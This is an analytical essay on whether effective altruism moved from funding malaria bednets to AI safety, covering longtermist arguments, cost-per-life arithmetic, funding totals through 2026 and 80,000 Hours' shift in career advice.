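# The longtermist turn in effective altruism: from bednets to AI risk

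## What is the claim, and why would anyone move from bednets to AI risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. In *Frequent questions & honest objections*, the movement describes itself as both a research field and a network of donors, charities and workers. It took shape in Oxford around 2009 and focused on global health and development, which means helping people now living in poor countries. Many people now know it better for AI safety, which covers research, policy and training meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. People inside and outside the movement disagree about how far it shifted from global health to AI safety, and about whether it should have.

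Effective altruism's philosophical starting point is an essay that predates the movement. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote it in November 1971, when war and a cyclone had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute, and Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* summarises and reprints it. Singer's principle is that people who can prevent something bad, without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer then argued that it makes no moral difference whether the child is near or whether other people could also help. If he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, and buying new clothes just to look good is wrong.

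Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, took this seriously enough to commit a large part of his income to effective charities. He and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009, and 64 people joined within a year, according to the organization's *Our History*. Members pledge at least 10% of their income, and 11,189 have now taken the pledge.

Singer's argument leaves open which charity should get the money. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, tries to answer that question by finding the most cost-effective global health programmes it can and directing donations to them. The standard example is the bednet, an insecticide-treated net that protects people from malaria mosquitoes while they sleep. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and a net costs a few dollars.

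Effective altruists hold that people should choose among cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety, by how much good each allows, whatever their prior attachments. They call this principle cause neutrality. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the example of a donor who values everyone's welfare equally and finds that dementia research is not the best way to help. That donor should not fund it, even if a relative had the disease. The principle is also compatible with the whole movement working on a single cause, as Schubert points out in *Understanding cause neutrality*. So a donor who bought bednets one year and funded AI research ten years later might have kept the same principles and changed only their estimate of which does more good.

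Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. It is the view most often credited with or blamed for the move from bednets to AI risk. Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, traces the word to MacAskill in 2017. MacAskill made the case to general readers in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. Plant (2023), in the critical review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, sets out the three premises of that case: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better.

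The argument for the first premise applies Singer's point about distance in space to distance in time. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a trail and a child later cuts herself on it, the cut is equally bad whether it happens next week or in a century. The second premise rests on arithmetic. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, and the population stays at its current size, some eighty trillion people are still to come, ten thousand for each person alive. The third premise leads to AI. The effects of most things people do today will have faded in a thousand years, but extinction is permanent. Longtermists therefore give special weight to existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They rank misaligned AI and engineered pathogens as the most probable of these risks, according to *The toxic ideology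 of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy.

### The claim in 2022, and what became of it

The publicity for MacAskill's book presented EA as having moved from buying bednets to preventing human extinction, above all from AI. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, from October 2022, describes longtermism moving from the fringes of the movement to the front, with a growing number of effective altruists putting AI and biosecurity ahead of mosquito nets and vitamin A. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* contrasts the new book with MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* of 2015, in which $100 spent on nets in Africa could do more good than $1,000 spent on almost anything else. MacAskill describes the same shift in his own views and, as Plant reports, says he used to think the best way to help others was to help the global poor, until other people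 persuaded him of longtermism.

The most discussed account of the shift was *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, a New Yorker profile of MacAskill published in August 2022 (Lewis-Kraus, 2022). It describes a movement that set out to help the global poor and now worried about runaway AI. The subtitle is a question about whether MacAskill's followers have "seen our threats clearly, or lost their way."

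Lewis-Kraus found more than a change of cause. Money was no longer scarce, and more and more of it went back into the community, paying for recruitment, laundry services for student groups, and retreats about how to run retreats. Josh Morrison, a kidney donor who founded a pandemic-response organisation, was uneasy about the "Ponzi-ishness" of it. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer complained that people had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Sam Bankman-Fried because he had all the money. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was then a leading donor and was later convicted of fraud. Dissidents told Lewis-Kraus that the leaders would say anything in public to maximise their impact. He thought some of the rumours were overstated, but he described a core group debating how to present its view that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI.

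Lewis-Kraus treated the shift as real but was suspicious of how it came about. He found it convenient that a circle of moral philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that the future depended on people like themselves, though he did not say they were wrong. In passages that readers picked out in the EA Forum's thread on *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, he allows that outsiders could see "a chipper doomsday cult", while members see themselves as working out how to spend limited resources. Several effective altruists in the thread liked the piece, and one judged it neither uncritical praise nor an attack.

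"From bednets to AI" combines at least four claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. The first is about ideas: leading effective altruists came to think that the long-term future, and AI in particular, mattered more than global poverty. Dated books and essays can test this, and MacAskill's account of his own conversion supports it. The second is about money, and testing it requires grant records, both in dollars and as shares of the total, because spending on AI can rise steeply while spending on nets rises too. The third is about careers, meaning the jobs members take and the jobs recommended by advisers, above all 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation that MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011. The fourth is about public image, or what outsiders think of when they hear the name "effective altruism". A magazine profile is good evidence about image and decent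 evidence about ideas, but rather poor evidence about money, because a reporter will naturally write about what is new.

By September 2026, some people's image of effective altruism (EA) no longer included bednets at all. That month, executives at AI companies had warned about catastrophic risks, and some people in the field were calling for slower development. The Trump administration responded by attacking EA as the source of AI "doom". Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026) collected examples for Fortune in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the US military into submission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty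 dystopian". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, places groups with EA links in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for regulation. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, also describes the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

In 2022, critics objected that EA was neglecting the poor for a fantasy about machines. The officials now object that it has too much influence over how Americans think about AI, a complaint unrelated to poverty. Their explanation of public worry is weak. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and a movement with about eleven thousand pledged donors is unlikely to have persuaded them all. EA has more plausibly had influence inside the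 AI companies, where many of its members went to work.

### The arithmetic of switching

Plant's first objection to MacAskill is that the three premises don't establish a priority. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would conclude that helping philosophers is a key priority of our time. The argument also needs a comparison with other uses of the money. Effective altruists usually compare the cost per life saved, and a simplified calculation shows why someone who cared only about saving lives might move from bednets to AI risk.

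The figure for nets is a real estimate. For a 2026 programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) gives a cost of $276 million and expects 67,000 fewer deaths, or about $4,100 for each death averted. The figures for AI are illustrative. They assume that somebody can spend $1 billion on AI safety and lower the probability of human extinction by some small amount. The cost per life is then

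cost per expected life = money spent ÷ (cut in extinction probability × number of people counted)

| What $1 billion buys | People counted | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets, at the 2026 estimate | People whom malaria would kill | About 240,000 | About $4,100 |
| Extinction risk down by 1 in 100,000 (illustrative) | 8 billion now living | 80,000 | $12,500 |
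| Extinction risk down by 1 in 100,000 (illustrative) | 8 billion living and 100 billion future people | 1.08 million | About $930 |
| Extinction risk down by 1 in 10,000 (illustrative) | 8 billion now living | 800,000 | $1,250 |

If spending $1 billion on AI work lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, and only living people count, the same money spent on bednets would save about three times as many lives in expectation. If 100 billion future people also count, AI work would save more than four times as many lives as bednets. If the reduction is 1 in 10,000, AI work would save more lives even without counting future people.

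The table counts expected lives saved. A 1 in 100,000 cut in risk counts as 80,000 lives because it is a tiny chance of saving eight billion, but it will almost certainly save nobody. A donor who would rather be nearly sure of saving somebody therefore has a reason to prefer nets, and the table leaves that reason out. The table also treats all lives alike, though nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. And it assumes that a further billion could all be spent on nets as cheap as these, which is doubtful.

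Counting only people alive today, AI work would save as many lives in expectation as bednets if $1 billion lowered the risk by about 1 in 33,000. If it lowered the risk by only 1 in 100,000, matching bednets would require also counting about 16 billion future people, roughly twice the number alive today. With MacAskill's figure of eighty trillion future people, a reduction of 1 in 330 million would be enough.

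The two ways of getting from nets to AI depend on different beliefs. The row with 100 billion future people is the longtermist one, and Plant disputes its moral premise. He argues that the people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they ever exist depends on what we do, whereas a child in Congo already exists and can be harmed. Many philosophers accept something like the slogan that morality favours making people happy and is indifferent about making happy people. Another difficulty is the non-identity problem. What we do now changes who is born later, so an action that improves the far future mostly replaces one set of people with another and makes nobody in particular better off. MacAskill's answer is roughly the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it, so an extra happy life makes the world better even if it is not better *for* anyone.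 Plant complains that MacAskill defends this view in about four pages and yet calls the premises simple. Anyone who rejects it can disregard the $930 row.

The $1,250 row would still hold, because it assumes nothing about unborn people, only that AI might kill the people now alive and that money can reduce that risk. Plant makes a related objection to MacAskill, arguing that people already have reason to care about AI, pandemics and war, so longtermism is neither necessary nor sufficient to make them priorities. He adds that GPT-4 was released between the book and his review, and that artificial general intelligence had come to look like a very present concern. An effective altruist who took up AI safety after 2022 may therefore have become much more worried about AI without becoming a longtermist.

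### Measured deaths and guessed risks

The main objection to the table is that its first row is a different kind of number from the other three. In his introduction to The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein contrasted effective altruists who fund what randomised trials have shown to save lives cheaply with others who end up "obsessed with much more speculative threats". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, told MIT Technology Review that she found it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving.

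The evidence for nets really is much stronger. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* cites a systematic review of studies in several countries, which implies that a year of effective protection lowers a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. GiveWell's researchers then checked the effect in Congo. Because net campaigns reach provinces at different times, the researchers could compare nearby households on either side of a province border when only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths both fell after campaigns. GiveWell also hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

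Even so, the $4,100 figure is an estimate. The malaria death rate for children in Congo comes from a model based on little direct data, and GiveWell thinks its figure for malaria's share of child deaths could plausibly be off by 30% either way. Its best guess is that the nets are 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8 times between the 25th and 75th percentiles. That range translates very roughly to between $3,200 and $12,200 per death averted. The high end is just below the $12,500 in the least favourable AI case.

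But that uncertainty is a factor of about four, and surveys can narrow it. No similar survey is possible for AI, because nobody can compare a province that had AI safety research with one that did not, and a drop from one small risk to a smaller one would not show up in death counts. Changing the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 reverses the ranking, and the choice between them rests on judgement alone. A sceptic could estimate 1 in 10 million with equal confidence, which would put the cost per living person saved at $1.25 million.

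Supporters of the move reply that ignoring the unmeasured risk is also a guess. A donor who cares only about lives saved and gives everything to bednets is acting as if $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 33,000. No trial supports that number either. Human extinction has no past cases, so a donor who funded only what trials have tested would never pay to prevent it, however likely it became.

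This seems right, but it only removes the presumption that nets win whenever the evidence on AI is thin. It does not supply a better estimate, and it is least convincing in the cases where longtermists most need it. Someone with relevant knowledge might have some basis for thinking that a research programme lowers a risk by more than 1 in 33,000. But once the calculation includes eighty trillion people, itiscorrect only if someone can tell 1 in 330 million from zero, and it is hard to see what basis anyone could have for that. Plant raises a similar worry using history. MacAskill's longest example of people changing the long-term future is the abolition of slavery, and even if the early abolitionists brought that forward by a generous 300 years, this is a short time compared with a million. The comparison is a stronger objection to attempts to improve humanity's values than to attempts to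 keep humanity alive, since averting a catastrophe saves everyone who would have died in it. But the future people in the table will exist only if nothing else kills humanity in the meantime.

The table also assumes that money spent on AI safety lowers the risk, but such spending could raise it. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned grantmaker (now called Coefficient Giving), reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Someone could accept the table's arithmetic and still think that this grant made the danger worse.

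## Where has the money gone?

Two organisations handle most of what people count as EA money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell directs donations from tens of thousands of people and some of Coefficient's money. The movement has no official accounts, so anyone who wants a total has to decide which funders to include and avoid counting the same dollar twice.

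Most figures for the early years come from Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022). Maule compiled public grant records and found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. Global health received nearly all the tracked money in 2012 and about 54% in 2022. Animal welfare reached 16% in 2019 and then fell to about 5%. Open Philanthropy did not make its first longtermist grant until 2015.

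The amount going to global health still rose. GiveWell alone raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021. Global health's share fell because other causes started from almost nothing and grew faster.

The 54% is partly a forecast. Maule calculated it partway through 2022 and assumed that a new donor, the Future Fund, would keep giving until the end of the year. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Readers of Maule's post worked out that it had supplied $97 million of the $139.5 million in longtermist grants recorded so far that year, including $30 million for biosecurity and $20 million for AI. It had given about $34 million more to EA's own infrastructure. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) lists $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill had ties to both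 organisations and advised the fund.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The rest of the forecast money never came, and some grantees faced demands to return what they had already received. Global health's actual share of 2022 funding was therefore probably higher than 54%.

Later trends are harder to establish. An EA Forum user called Jacco extended the series in *Historical EA funding data: 2025 update* and at first concluded that EA funding had declined steadily since FTX and that AI was crowding out global health. The data did not clearly support the claim about AI. A commenter calculated that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 13% for long-term causes and 9% for global health, though global health lost more in dollars.

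Jacco later withdrew some of the conclusions because the data left out too much money. The first version estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants at roughly $195 million by doubling the total for January to June. GiveWell expected $350 million and eventually committed $418 million. Open Philanthropy's public database may also have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that covers AI and pandemics. After Jacco corrected for these gaps and added two more funders, total funding appeared to be growing rather than falling, while GiveWell's held steady. But the corrected years include unpublished grants and the earlier years don't, so the 9% and 13% figures are weak evidence.

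### The surge of 2026

The funders' own totals are more reliable for recent years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives the comparable totals for global health in 2025 and 2026, and an earlier GiveWell announcement gives the 2024 total.

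| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient: AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell: all grants | $397 million | $418 million | About $1 billion expected |

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments were less than half the size of GiveWell's grants in 2024, but the two are about equal in 2026. Most people did not expect this, including Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

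GiveWell's jump also depends on Coefficient. In December 2025 Coefficient set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and the following July it raised that to $1 billion. The new total is nearly double what it had directed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). It called the increase a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state", so the two lines in the table may diverge again.

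In August 2026 both kinds of giving set records. On 24 August Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient paid $212 million of this and GiveWell paid $64 million. The money will buy about 90 million nets for distribution between 2027 and 2029. Without it, ten of the country's 26 provinces would have entered that period with no funding for nets. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* adds that nets last only 18 to 24 months in Congo, so several provinces with a lot of malaria will get new ones every two years. GiveWell thinks about half of the nets would have reached people without the grant.

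In the same month, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, more than in the whole of 2025. Around this time it approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The biggest single grant went to nets, but the AI portfolio as a whole received $140 million more than Coefficient's share of that grant. A reporter could accurately have described the month as a return to bednets by EA's main funder or as its highest spending on AI to date.

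One month is a small sample, and Coefficient may have approved the net grant before announcing it. Both sums also cover several years. The nets will go out over three years, and Coefficient's recent AI grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

### Two claims from November 2026

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI". eNCA published the interview on 9 November in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Two weeks later, Jacob Davis argued nearly the opposite in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Of the roughly $840 million in grants he counted from Coefficient in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI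 safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development.

Davis's figures cover only Coefficient. Adding GiveWell's $418 million raises global health's share, but some of that money came from Coefficient and must be counted only once. The exact amount Coefficient gave through GiveWell in 2025 is not public, so the table shows the totals if none of Coefficient's $150 million for global health went through GiveWell and if all of it did.

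| 2025 grants counted | Long-term risk | Global health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient alone | $490 million of $840 million (58%) | $150 million (18%) |
| Coefficient and GiveWell, no overlap | $490 million of $1,258 million (39%) | $568 million (45%) |
| Coefficient and GiveWell, full overlap | $490 million of $1,108 million (44%) | $418 million (38%) |

Davis found long-term risk ahead by more than three to one, but including GiveWell makes it roughly a tie. Global health is ahead if the overlap was below $78 million, and long-term risk is ahead if it was above. Either is possible, because Coefficient's payments averaged a little more than $50 million a year over the previous decade, but GiveWell described $175 million as roughly in line with past support.

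Unpublished grants make it more likely that long-term risk received more money than global health. Coefficient says it directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least $160 million more than Davis found. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its grants for people and farm animals, a category that also includes housing and economic growth, at over $400 million. That leaves very roughly $600 million for catastrophic risks, or 60% of the total, so Davis's proportions are about right. Global health, with GiveWell included, would then have received between $418 million and about $620 million. Long-term risk probably received more in 2025, but nobody outside Coefficient can calculate how much more.

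Robinson, however, was talking about AI, not long-term risk in general, which includes pandemics. In 2024 GiveWell's grants were more than twice Coefficient's AI commitments, and global health had received most of the money over the previous decade. "Much more" is fair for those years, but Robinson used the present tense. In 2025 global health was ahead by between a fifth and three-quarters, if $351 million is the right figure for AI. That figure may be too low, because it might leave out some of Coefficient's policy grants, and other funders also pay for AI safety. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, global health will no longer be ahead.

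The two men also disagree about whose money to count. Davis looked mainly at Coefficient, which is the better guide to what committed effective altruists choose when they control a large budget. GiveWell should be included if the question is where the movement's research and advice have directed money, even though many of its donors may never have called themselves effective altruists. A commenter on Jacco's update suggested that most money for EA-style charities may come from funders whom nobody counts, since evidence-based work on global poverty is older than EA. Including all of that money would put global health far in front, but it would reveal little about effective altruists.

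### Did AI take money from global health?

In *Caring about the future doesn't mean ignoring the present*, a Vox article of August 2022, the journalist Kelsey Piper accepted that people not yet born should be a key priority. She thought effective altruists would be doing "an obvious and immediate harm" if they had stopped helping people alive today. But GiveWell was raising more money than ever, which suggested to her that the trade-off between helping present and future people "is a myth" (Piper, 2022).

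Several people in the EA Forum discussion of Piper's article pointed out that growth in global health funding doesn't show that longtermism took no money from it. Global health might have received even more if the movement had never taken up longtermism. One commenter who made this argument worked full-time on reducing existential risk and thought the sacrifice could well be worth it, but wanted effective altruists to admit they were making one. Another objected that Piper was reassuring readers about the wrong thing, because if AI work really does more good, moving money to it is the whole point of choosing between causes.

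Coefficient's description of its budgeting supports the critics. Berger writes in the 2025 letter that Coefficient has historically tried to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, and to move money wherever it would do more. If a funder that works this way comes to rate AI grants more highly, it will take money from something else unless its budget grows. Berger writes that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

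Coefficient Giving's budget has grown, and nearly every fund has more to spend in 2026 than in 2025. Coefficient says it increased funding for GiveWell so sharply mainly because it now expects more future giving from Good Ventures and other funders, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce much of the new philanthropy. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. So AI work competes with bednets for Coefficient's money, but expected wealth from AI is also one reason Coefficient feels able to fund so many bednets.

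Spending on AI probably did reduce funding for global health in the years when budgets were tighter. When Coefficient made its previous commitment to GiveWell, in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025, while Coefficient's AI commitments doubled. We can't know the size of the reduction without knowing what Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise have done with the money. They might have kept it invested and spent it on nets later. GiveWell estimates that the Congo nets avert one death for every $4,100 spent. At that rate, August's AI commitments would have averted about 86,000 deaths. Opportunities to fund nets at that price may run out, but GiveWell lowered its minimum standard in 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and still says that needs far exceed the money it expects to raise.

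### Do effective altruists fund each other?

Davis also argues that AI safety funding mostly spreads money around a self-selecting community, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships, and that EA has become "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. This complaint would hold even if AI deserved all the money, and it is not new. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes a critic who says that core EA once ranked donations to elite universities among the worst forms of charity, and now regards support for privileged students there as one of the best. The Future Fund made grants to organisations close to its own advisers, which fits Davis's description.

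According to Berger, so few people worked on AI safety in 2015 that Coefficient had hardly anyone to fund, so it paid to train more. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

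This explains why the money went to a small circle, just as a funder of cancer research pays cancer researchers, but it doesn't settle whether the circle spends the money well. The 80% figure shows that trainees find jobs in the field, but Coefficient pays for many of those jobs too. The field is also socially close. Berger discloses in a footnote to the letter that his wife joined the MATS staff in December. Grants also get less review than before. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. The institute is meant to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, so money does reach people outside the usual circle, but a process that fast relies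 heavily on whom the grantmakers already trust.

Davis also argues that AI safety fails EA's own test of being neglected, since Anthropic has just listed its shares at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. This point is weaker, because the valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, and there can be plenty of money for building AI but little for making it safe. The complaint about circulation also covers only part of the budget, since Coefficient's bednets will go to families in Congo who are not effective altruists.

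### Anthropic's promised billions

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the sums its founders and staff have promised would far exceed everything given so far. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, by TechCrunch's estimate, and the company would match it with roughly $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The employees' pledges alone are almost nine times the total of all the grants Maule found for 2012 to 2022.

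Very little of this has reached a charity. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares, and most other holders up to 180 days. Anthropic has already committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and similar groups. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

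Nobody knows how the donors will divide the rest between causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for the global poor and for wild animals preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to expand quickly. Peter Singer called the windfall a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty. But many of the donors work on AI, and some joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

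Effective altruists have based plans on a single volatile fortune before. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and other large donors are heavily exposed to such a fall. A commenter on Chen's questions cited Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. A crash would hurt funding for bednets as well as AI safety, because Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell depends largely on money Coefficient expects donors to give later.

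## Did careers and members' priorities change too?

Most effective altruists never control a grant budget, but they can choose where to work. The organization 80,000 Hours has advised them on that choice since 2011, and its reviews of its own work are the best record of how its advice changed.

80,000 Hours' best-known early idea was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Habiba Islam heard the organisation's first presentation as an Oxford student in 2011 and pledged to give away everything she earned above £25,000. She trained as a barrister and became a consultant at PwC. In 2018 MacAskill and 80,000 Hours separately encouraged her to apply for an administrative job at two Oxford institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. She decided she was happy to work on improving the long-run future and took the job. 80,000 Hours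 told her story in the notes to its 2018 review as an example of a career it had changed.

By then 80,000 Hours thought the movement needed skilled people more than money. Of the 32 career changes that 80,000 Hours (2016) rated most highly in 2015 and 2016, sixteen were to jobs at EA organisations, five were to earning to give, and four were to AI safety or machine learning. Only one person, the founder of a start-up for the global poor, had clearly chosen global poverty, though some of the sixteen at EA organisations may have worked on it too. A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), technical AI safety was the largest focus. Earning to give was the last of the major categories, with four people, and global health was not a major category.

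80,000 Hours chose which changes to rate highly, so these counts reflect its own priorities as well as its readers' decisions. But they are a fairly good guide to when its advice shifted. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, six years before the New Yorker profile.

### The 2025 decision

For nine years 80,000 Hours ranked AI first but still advised people on many other causes. In early 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it explained that AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that people could still influence the laws and norms for AGI, because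 governments and companies had not yet settled them, and that it was well placed to get more people into the work while they still could.

80,000 Hours admitted that it would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI and spend less on building the EA community, so both would become more neglected. Old articles would stay online, but it might not promote them. It called the decision a bet that might fail, and denied that its values had changed. That June, its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list.

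When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the decision on the EA Forum, one member was "deeply saddened" and wanted it to launch the AI work under a new name. The member argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace a careers service with thirteen years of refinement and public trust. The member added that if AGI was five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. 80,000 Hours replied that the real question was how to use its existing staff and website, which did not convey the urgency it felt. It still considered work on nuclear and biological risks important, and it saw the change as less of a break because it had openly put AI first for years.

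That is a good answer to anyone who felt misled, but a weaker one to people who had never agreed with the ranking. Someone interested in malaria or factory farming could use the old site and ignore its top recommendation, but 80,000 Hours now sends them to groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030", but it now says "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. The difference matters for some career choices, because someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 would finish in time to influence AGI that arrives in 2034, but not in 2030. It matters less for the choice between causes, because a new graduate would still be early in their career in 2035.

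Six months after lengthening its forecast, 80,000 Hours narrowed its advice again. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager wrote that AI models had improved faster than expected that year and that a plateau now seemed very unlikely. The board still lists junior jobs in those areas, mainly because 80,000 Hours hopes they will teach people skills they can later use on AI. The manager conceded that work outside AI "remains much more tractable" (easier to make progress on) and that the decision could be wrong.

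### How many people changed jobs?

The 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough measure of the shift toward AI jobs. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports a monthly average of 63 AI-related jobs in 2023 and 105 in 2024. 80,000 Hours (2025) puts total vacancies at 5,210 in 2023 and 5,498 in 2024. If both sources count vacancies in the same way, AI's share of listings rose from about 15% to 23%, so more than three-quarters were still in other areas before the 2025 decision.

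The board's users have been much more interested in AI than those shares suggest. Since the decision, about 88% of users have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. This is partly because 80,000 Hours has been highlighting AI jobs and raising its bar for other jobs.

Figures for people who actually changed jobs are less informative. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found positions through its job board in 2024, and its *Half-year update* (2026) adds about 181 placements found by surveying employers. It doesn't break down either number by cause, or the 1,317 advising calls it held in 2024. 80,000 Hours (2026) says its headhunting team, which works for organisations trying to make advanced AI go well, has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. There also seems to be no public count of EA conference attendance by cause. So although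 we know what the main career adviser recommended, we don't know how many effective altruists left global health for AI.

### What members say they prioritise

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which covers beliefs rather than jobs. Respondents choose whether to take part, so they may not represent the movement, and the questions have changed over the years. Wording alone can decide which cause comes first. In the *EA Survey 2019*, global poverty was the most popular cause when respondents rated a list of specific causes, but when they had to pick one broad area, the largest share (41%) chose the long-term future.

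Despite those limits, the trend away from global poverty is fairly clear. In 2015 it was well ahead of other causes. In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they had changed cause since joining. Of those who named their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty, so very roughly a quarter of everyone who answered had moved away from it. Fewer people moved towards it. Among respondents who picked global poverty as their one broad area, 84% had never changed cause, compared with 45% of those who picked the long-term future.

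By 2024, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty as a priority. Of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes that year, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them. Respondents would give 35.0% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term, and 24.3% to animals. The long-term share is well below the roughly 60% of Coefficient's 2025 giving that went to catastrophic risks.

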